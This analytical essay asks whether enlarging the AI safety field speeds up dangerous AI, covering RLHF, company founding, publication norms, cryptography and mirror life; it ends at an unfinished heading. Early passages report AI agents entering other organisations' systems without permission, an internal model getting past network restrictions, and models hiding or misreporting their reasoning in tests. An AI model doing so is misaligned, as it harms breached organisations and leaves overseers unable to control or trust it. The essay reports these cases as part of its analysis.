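Thirty thousand agents running copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so they provide fewer independent chances of an unusual discovery than thirty thousand human researchers. They may also provide fewer independent objections to a bad idea. However, one company can stop all its agents at once, which nobody can do to an open field.

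Keeping models closed has not prevented accidents. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during testing. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, traces some of the most serious of these events to unreleased models, so restrictions on publication could not have stopped them.

Outsiders know about the acceleration at Anthropic largely because the company invited METR to assess it, and they can check little of what METR found. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and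 risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish and Amodei helped write the 2020 scaling paper, which gave other companies something close to a plan for building more capable models. Their caution about publishing now may reflect what they learned from that. Secrecy also helps a company with competitors, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety.

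METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outside researcher without access to the nonpublic evidence could not have raised that possibility with much confidence.

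### The models held back in 2026

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described models that were hard to control in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

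The sources were anonymous, and people worried about safety may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Some of what they described has support on the record. OpenAI had already announced in September that it would hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal model got past the restrictions on its network access, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (unwire.hk, 2026).

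Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) and had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

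AI companies nevertheless continued to release new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1. All eight had closed weights, but if open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, similar models might be available to download by the spring of 2027.

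A critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing. The newsletter still infers that some delay took place, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. That is reasonable, but it means the public is relying on securities law for information about safety.

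The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Judging by the dates in METR's report, the company's last three internal models finished training roughly four to six weeks apart, so 14 days is a third to a half of the usual interval. The wait would slow development by less than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime and safety work is exempt.

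A company's own researchers can still use a model that it withholds from the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. Holding models back also makes closed companies' lead look smaller than it is if researchers measure it from release dates. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back one of its Mythos models from February to June. An open-weight model that matched it four months after release would be eight months behind Anthropic. Anthropic would also have had the model for four months before outside researchers could test the released version.

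## Does enlarging the AI safety field speed up dangerous AI?

AI safety is the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Some critics think the field has brought dangerous AI closer. They say its researchers had ideas that made AI more useful, its members and donors started companies that now compete to build the strongest systems, and its assurances make AI easier to sell. People who feared the dangers of AI did help to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which built many of the most powerful models. If the critics are right, recruiting more people to AI safety could add to the risk those recruits want to reduce.

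Part of this complaint is that safety work can speed up the growth of AI's general abilities as a side effect, which researchers call a capabilities externality.

### Human feedback

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched two short clips of the figure moving and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

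P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The figure then practised by trial and error to earn high scores. In the team's experiments with games and simulated robots, people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still endorses his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would turn to its deeper problems, such as what to do when a person can't tell whether an AI's work is good. Several more ambitious alignment proposals rely on the same techniques.

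Human feedback also made language models more useful. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a piece of text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI had trained the smaller model on answers written by people before using human feedback, so feedback was not the only cause of the improvement. OpenAI used both methods to train ChatGPT.

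### How much did ChatGPT owe to it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, challenged the essay in the comments. Habryka thought that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He argued that earlier chatbots had struggled mainly because companies could not control what the chatbots said. Christiano replied that those chatbots ran on much weaker models. He attributed ChatGPT's success to easy public access and to how little people knew about recent progress. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

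The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the earlier one on good examples and the later one with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the text used for initial training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an account that partly supports Christiano. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, he says that developers had been able to use ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months, and that OpenAI had kept urging them to build something people could talk to. This suggests that a good model wasn't enough to cause a boom, but it doesn't show that the boom could have happened without human feedback. A reader also objected that OpenAI had long banned most interesting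 chatbots, which would help explain why nobody had built one.

Habryka found better evidence for his view in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened its users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, companies may have needed human feedback to make a chatbot they could sell. But the guess may have been wrong, and the chatbot could have misbehaved for other reasons.

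Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure. He guessed that the increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and should count for three to five times as much. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks would give a speed-up of about 3 to 10 weeks.

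Neither figure fully accounts for Habryka's larger worry, a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by starting a race between companies. Meta moved staff and computing power into products after the launch, which is some evidence of a race, though nobody can say by how many weeks it sped up AI development.

Christiano also guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, or perhaps a few days in total. He thought others would soon have used human feedback anyway. In his comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said that the team that built ChatGPT worked under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who would have done the same or "something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided the work if someone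 had persuaded him that it would help to commercialise AI.

The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that others would soon have done the same work. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano replied that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner or in a different way, and that this still matters a great deal. His answer is reasonable, but it applies equally to the harms. He can't count the benefits of having human feedback early and dismiss the harms because others would have developed it anyway.

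### Founders and funders

The safety field's role in founding companies is easier to document. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested early. He had started worrying about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher.

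Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly because Musk did not trust Google with such a powerful technology. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano had advised the foundation in 2015 on whether to fund AI, according to its notes. He was highly uncertain whether faster progress would be good or bad overall, but he thought a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of the money sped up AI, because it might push other researchers towards safety.

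Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. Most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a major donor to work on AI risk.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, so it is not a careful estimate. But he was in a good position to know why people started OpenAI.

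The founders hoped that careful people would reach powerful AI first and have time to make it safe, but each new company also gave the others a competitor. The journalist Karen Hao describes in her history of OpenAI how safety became a reason to build larger models. Amodei wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss values with, and he later argued for making GPT-3 as large as possible but not releasing it immediately. OpenAI trained it on about 10,000 chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

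Hao doubts that someone else would have done this at about the same time. Google's head of research proposed pooling computing for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an uncertain project. One critic of Anthropic's founders guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, though Google already had the transformer, the money and the chips. A few years is far more than anyone has plausibly claimed for human feedback alone.

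Christiano partly agrees. He thinks that if people concerned about safety have sped up AI, they did so almost entirely by getting the field to spend more on larger models, especially GPT-3. He doesn't count this as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved set out to make a big advance in capabilities.

### Making AI easier to sell

A company may hesitate to release a system that could embarrass it. Altman's interviewer said that Google had told its employees its chatbot was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Safety research can remove this obstacle. Critics add that such research makes AI more attractive to investors and more acceptable to governments, even if the most serious dangers remain.

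Concern about safety also helps AI companies recruit. In 2023, one critic complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to improve AI safety, including jobs in IT support and product engineering. The organisation removed one listing and kept the rest. People who take such jobs for safety reasons may end up doing ordinary commercial work.

No one seems to have measured how much money or talent these assurances bring in. Christiano thinks it unwise in any case to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He also expects that people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realised their mistake. This last argument holds only if the faster investment makes up for nearly all of the delay.

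### The argument over side effects

In his January 2023 interview, Altman said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", because progress in one has helped the other. Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, discussed this view in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, and neither fully accepted it. Christiano said that what matters is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of ability. He argued that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so reaching the dangerous level sooner doesn't help.

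They disagreed about what safety researchers should do. Hendrycks wanted them to choose work that does not measurably improve general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, which help with almost any task. In image recognition, researchers can measure general ability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Training a system to resist images designed to fool it improves safety but tends to lower that accuracy. He thought research on detecting unusual inputs, finding hidden malicious behaviour and understanding how models work could also avoid improving general abilities.

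Hendrycks's earlier writing gives an example of how to measure this. Image systems that score higher on ImageNet also tend to be better at noticing images unlike any they have seen, so a researcher could claim progress on safety just by building a more accurate system. But if the trend continued, a system with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88% on a common measure of noticing unusual images, where guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks wants researchers to improve that score by more than the trend predicts from accuracy alone.

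He similarly separates goals that mix safety with capabilities. Making an AI truthful can mean making its beliefs accurate, making its confidence match its accuracy, or making it report what it believes. He counts accurate beliefs as a capability and the other two as safety.

Christiano thought hardly any useful safety work would pass a strict test. Companies hold back products that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so research that fixes these faults makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks answered that he was concerned with general ability, and that a product can become more valuable without becoming more capable. This answers part of Christiano's objection, but valuable products also attract investment, which pays for more capable systems.

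They also disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Hendrycks could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to such research. Christiano thought the side effects were often far from zero. Another commenter pointed to a December 2022 paper in which researchers designed a new kind of language model and tested their designs on tasks inspired by a mechanism that interpretability researchers at Anthropic had found in transformers. Interpretability can therefore influence how people build models, though one example is weak evidence of how often it does.

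Hendrycks agreed that in principle the ratio of safety to capabilities is what counts. But he did not trust researchers to estimate it, because competition and wishful thinking would lead them to overrate the safety benefits of work they already wanted to do. He thought a strict rule was especially important if the field was to take on large numbers of people. Christiano preferred to compare the quantities directly:

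value = safety progress − X × speed-up

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of capabilities progress. He said he would rather have ten units of safety and one of capabilities than one unit of safety and none of capabilities. That follows if X is less than 9, since 10 − X is then greater than 1. Neither of them gave a value for X, so each could accept the formula and keep his own view.

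They were closer on whether researchers should build larger models sooner to study their dangers. Christiano did not think they should, since much of that work could wait until such models existed anyway. He also thought OpenAI's critics should blame the publicity around ChatGPT more than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot much earlier and used it for research without attracting attention.

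### The 1% and 3% guesses

Christiano estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more researchers working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and because progress also depends on computing power. He called this a rough argument that people should check against the facts of each case.

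The 3% figure implies a crowding exponent of about 0.3 in the earlier growth model. This is fairly close to the 0.26 estimated from Anthropic's figures for 2026, but that estimate is too uncertain to confirm the 0.3.

The 1% figure also depends on how much each safety researcher adds to capabilities. The table gives the speed-up when there is one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers:

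| Contribution of a safety researcher, compared with a capabilities researcher | Speed-up with exponent 0.3 | Speed-up with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| One third | 1% | 2.3% |
| Equal | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Five times | 13% | 33% |

Christiano's guess therefore holds if crowding is strong and safety researchers contribute, on average, less than about a third as much to capabilities as people who work on them full time. Most safety researchers seem likely to fall below that threshold, since they aren't trying to make AI more capable. The average is less certain, because a few people can have most of the influence. If one safety researcher in 20 contributes 100 times as much to capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher, and the other 19 contribute nothing, the average across all 20 is still five times an ordinary capabilities researcher's contribution.

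A 1% speed-up would make something ten years away arrive about five weeks sooner. Safety researchers could easily justify that if they made good use of the ten years. The one to two and a half years in the bottom row would be much harder to justify. The estimate also leaves out companies that safety researchers start, which may be the largest effect.

### Does one more person still matter?

In 2026, participants in an online debate disagreed about whether this history is a good guide to the effect of people who join the field now. One side argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI capabilities but a large share of those working on safety, so their effect on safety should usually matter more. This side conceded that the field had sped up AI in the past. At the time, few others took AGI seriously, so people who did had unusual influence. By 2026, the whole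 industry was pursuing AGI.

The model of crowding supports this argument. With an exponent of 0.3, one more person speeds up a field of 100 by about 0.3%, but a field of 10,000 by only 0.003%.

The other side replied that the number of people is misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge share of the past decade's progress, and both have close ties to the safety field. If founding them counts as capabilities work, safety-minded people did a significant part of that work. On this view, people who think for themselves about advanced AI still have unusual influence because they work out what will come next and others follow, while many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. Anthropic took the idea of AI improving itself more seriously than its rivals did, which may have helped it catch up from far behind. One participant thought METR was accelerating AI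 more than its founder realised. That is possible, since developers can use a good test of a model to see what to improve, but the participant gave no estimate.

Any judgment of what the safety field has done so far should count the founding of companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are its best-documented side effects. Whether this should affect someone's decision to join now depends on what that person is likely to do. Most newcomers will never start an AI company, and catching up with the leaders costs far more than it did in 2015. But Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to lead OpenAI's safety research, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within about three months. The average newcomer probably has less effect than before, though a few exceptional ones could still have a large one.

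### Do only careful companies adopt safety findings?

Another argument from 2026 suggests that safety research could backfire even if it had no effect on capabilities. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Careful companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
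4. Without strong regulation, careful companies will adopt more of the safety measures that researchers recommend than reckless companies will.

Suppose researchers show that a new set of checks is necessary. Only the careful companies adopt the checks, which slows them down. The reckless companies pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones. The most capable AI then belongs to a company that ignored the research. On this argument, the leading company would be more reckless in a world with strong safety research and weak regulation than in any of the alternatives.

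This argument depends on the claim that a lead grows by itself. If a careful company works 10% more slowly than an otherwise equal competitor and nothing else changes, it falls behind by about five weeks for every year of work. A gap that small might not matter, because companies can copy one another's advances. It becomes decisive only if being slightly ahead makes a company faster. AI that helps with AI research makes that more plausible than it used to be.

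The argument's proponent thinks its weakest premise is perhaps that careful companies are slower, and this seems right. Tests take time and computing power, and companies lose money when they refuse contracts. The proponent mentions that the American government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the defence department, but also admits that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Anthropic's delays in late 2026 were a disadvantage, yet METR estimated that its models had improved faster over the preceding year than before.

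Human feedback is also a counterexample to the argument that safety measures put careful companies at a disadvantage. It began as safety research, and every major AI company adopted some version of it because it made products better. Careful companies did not fall behind by using it. The argument therefore applies mainly to safety measures that cost more than they bring in, such as long tests before release, while the fear of capabilities externalities applies mainly to measures that pay for themselves. A critic can't easily make both complaints about the same finding, because a technique that speeds up everyone who uses it does not hold careful companies back.

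If the argument is sound, it is a stronger case for rules that bind every company than for doing less research. Its proponent recommends spending more on policy, if possible without cutting research budgets. Regulators would also need research to decide which safety measures to require.

### Publishing safety research anyway

A safety method helps only the people who know about it, so if several companies might build dangerous AI, secrecy would leave most of them without the best ways to control it. Publication also saves companies money, because they can copy a working method instead of paying to invent one. The savings should persuade at least some of the less careful companies to adopt safety methods.

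Publishing a method also lets other researchers find its faults. Training on human feedback teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, which may be wrong in ways people don't notice. Researchers outside AI companies have catalogued many such problems and proposed what companies should disclose about how they use the method. They could not have done this nearly as well if OpenAI had kept the method private. Christiano thinks building the basic version made its failures easier to study and gave people practical experience they will need for whatever replaces it.

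*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues, however, that making small advances slightly earlier can have large effects later, because others build on them. An interpretability paper might help someone design a more efficient model, and once the paper is public, nobody can limit its use to safety. Some alignment researchers have acknowledged this problem but do not want all interpretability work to stop.

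The case for publishing is strongest when a result mainly helps people detect or correct dangerous behaviour. It is much weaker when the result mainly makes models more capable and any safety benefit is only hoped for later. The 2020 scaling paper is an example of this weaker case, although several of its authors cared about safety. Many results fall in between, and they would be easier to judge under Hendrycks's proposal to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Such a test would still miss gains in ability that appear only after others build on the result.

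## Does a larger field bring enough scrutiny, talent and money to offset the risk?

People who welcome growth can reply that the researchers who might make a dangerous discovery are also best able to notice the danger. In a larger field, more people read each paper and find its errors sooner. Some students specialise in safety, and the field attracts funders who would have ignored a small one. Pathogen research has produced vaccines and antitoxins as well as altered viruses.

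The formula for harmful discoveries also applies to scrutiny. If each of 100 colleagues has an independent 1% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. With 500 colleagues, the chance is over 99%. A small field might therefore be the most dangerous kind, because it has enough people to make a discovery but too few to check it.

A larger field produces more dangers but also has more people who can deal with them, so whether growth lowers the risk depends on which increases faster.

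### The break-even condition

Suppose a field makes H harmful discoveries over some period, and a share u of them has no adequate defence. The number of undefended discoveries is H × u, so growth lowers the risk only if the undefended share falls faster than the number of harmful discoveries rises. If harmful discoveries rise by a fraction g, the share must fall by more than

g / (1 + g)

As an illustration, suppose that doubling a field raises harmful discoveries by 41%, which is the result of a crowding exponent of 0.5. The undefended share must then fall by more than 29%, say from 50% to below 35%. The condition is easier to meet when crowding is strong:

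| Crowding exponent | Rise in harmful discoveries when the field doubles | Fall needed in the undefended share | A share of 50% must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 38% | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If a field had defences against 50 of its 100 harmful discoveries, and doubling in size raised the total to 141, it would need defences against more than 91, or 83% more, to keep the number without defences from rising. If crowding affects defensive work equally, doubling the number of defenders would produce only 41% more defences, so a field that doubled while keeping the same mix of people would become more dangerous. It would need more than three times as many defenders to break even.

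However, one defence can work against many discoveries. A good mask filters viruses that nobody has studied, so a few general defences could quickly reduce the undefended share. The condition also treats all harmful discoveries as equally bad, but one undefended catastrophe could outweigh a hundred smaller dangers that researchers have dealt with. A defence must also be ready before an attack to protect the first victims.

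### Who can use a published result

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that determine whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only security, not the wider benefits of science.

How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway. It adds little if they would discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often also argue that another scientist would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

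The second factor is whether attackers can understand and apply what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without more knowledge and a large investment. Defensive research can also help attackers, because the design of a detection system may show how to evade it.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what researchers release. An original insight mainly helps very capable attackers, code helps less capable ones, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own.

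Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A warning about one of many hidden flaws is worth more to them than a warning about an obvious one. The benefit then depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread. There may be no solution if the weakness is fundamental to the system, if nobody can detect the attack, or if the attack would overwhelm any defence. Spreading a solution costs much more when thousands of landlords must change their locks than when one company can change a website's code.

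### Why software is a poor guide to AI

Computer security is a favourable case for openness. Researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and the public later, and many AI researchers have borrowed this model. OpenAI used the security term "responsible disclosure" when it called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped copy GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, and criticised OpenAI for waiting longer.

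Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software flaws are unusually easy to fix, as a comparison with their other examples suggests:

| Published knowledge | Is there an effective defence? | How hard is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Easy, through automatic updates |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Only giving up master keys | Hard, one building at a time |
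| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Perhaps none | – |
| How to enrich uranium (1960s) | Nothing adequate against a nuclear bomb | – |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Partial, through detection | Hard, because it may mean monitoring calls |

AI is often closer to the last example than to the first. Because it imitates people, it can be used to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The scam works because people recognise one another by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up.

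Detection offers limited protection. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such articles. After they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector for fake voices might be expensive to run and would sometimes flag real people's voices as fake.

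The likely defenders may also need the published research least, because companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers who could discover an important insight themselves, while many criminals could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Their argument is weaker for some newer dangers. AI agents that break into computers often exploit software flaws, which programmers can patch. A larger field could then help defenders, as computer security researchers expect, if people install the patches before attackers use the flaws.

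### Cryptography in the open

Academic cryptography developed in public even though the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted much of it kept secret. The NSA had faced little competition from universities until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing such work might break arms export laws, though the NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his group's research anyway. In 1981 a panel that included academics recommended only a voluntary system for sending papers to the NSA before publication.

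Public research exposed weaknesses in the ciphers that banks and companies used. When the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, Diffie and Hellman argued that its keys were too short. In 1998 a civil liberties group showed they were right by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The government chose a replacement through an open contest in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. The NSA later approved the winner for top secret information.

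Keeping a method of attack secret protected one cipher but left others vulnerable. By 1974, IBM researchers had discovered a powerful method and strengthened the future encryption standard against it, but they kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, and it was then used to break ciphers whose designers had not known about it.

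Shevlane and Dafoe mention cryptography as one of the more secretive fields, which is truer of intelligence agencies than of universities. The factors they identify help explain why openness worked well in cryptography. Effective defences existed, many organisations wanted them, and a few shared standards could spread a better cipher widely. A strong cipher is also a general defence, since it protects people from attackers they know nothing about.

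The NSA's fear was reasonable, because criminals and foreign governments can use strong encryption too. Outsiders can't tell how many attacks the agency would have prevented by reading more messages. Publication probably made most people's communications safer, but the NSA was trying to protect more than those communications.

### The warning about mirror life

Synthetic biology is a harder case, because there may be no defence against what it could produce. Most of life's important molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things mostly use only one form of each. Mirror life, which does not exist, would use the opposite forms. Mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, which rely heavily on molecular shape, and might have no natural predators.

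In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading choice. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that funders in the United States, China and Germany supported work in mirror biology. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended the meeting, recalls that none of the 80 or 90 researchers in the room thought mirror cells were a bad idea. His recollection appears in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, which dates the workshop to 2018.

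If 80 people had each had an independent 5% chance of seeing the danger, the chance that all of them missed it would have been less than 2%. They more likely shared a blind spot. Glass told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. Chemists didn't know how much progress biologists had made towards building cells, and biologists didn't know how large the mirror molecules had become. After another team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University had warned that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but nobody had seriously followed up on the warning.

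Much of the scrutiny of mirror cells began outside the group that wanted to build them. The foundation Open Philanthropy started compiling research on catastrophic biological risks in about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, the biochemist who had worried about publicity for the horsepox paper, to study biosecurity threats, including mirror cells. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a mistake in the argument, but none could.

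Synthetic biologists then joined the effort to disprove the danger. One of them, Kate Adamala, who had shared the original American grant for mirror-life research, became convinced that the risk was real, as did Glass. In December 2024 they and other scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal.

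Some institutions responded fairly quickly. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. The American government's July 2026 policy barred federal money for creating mirror organisms. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news.

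Most of this restraint is voluntary or depends on the funder. No government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Both claims could be true, since a laboratory can state a goal without working on it.

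The warning about mirror life is a good example of scientists scrutinising their own field, but it fits the break-even condition badly. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass says that none of those behind the warning could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere. Kalra and colleagues add that defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If they are right, the undefended share for this discovery is 100%, and scrutiny can help only by preventing the discovery.

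Growth in related fields makes prevention harder. DeMarco cites an estimate that scientists could create mirror microbes within 10 to 30 years for about $500 million. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the 2024 technical report predicts that well-intentioned research would probably produce mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. The geneticist George Church said a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy infeasible because the materials and skills are available worldwide. They recommend openness between countries, especially with China, so that no country suspects another of secretly building mirror life.

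The danger from mirror bacteria remains uncertain. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that they would compete poorly and were unlikely to survive well. British government advisers have noted that a mirror structure might make it harder for bacteria to infect ordinary cells, even if it helped them avoid the immune system. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science.

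If the sceptics are right, scrutiny may also hold back useful research. Adamala would stop research before anyone made a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Zhu wants to develop one because it might produce useful drugs more efficiently. The Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that research on mirror molecules continue, since it doesn't directly enable anyone to create mirror bacteria. The warning also created an attention hazard by telling many more people about a possible weapon. That risk may have been worth taking, because researchers and funders could hardly avoid a danger they hadn't heard of.

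### Has AI safety grown faster than AI?

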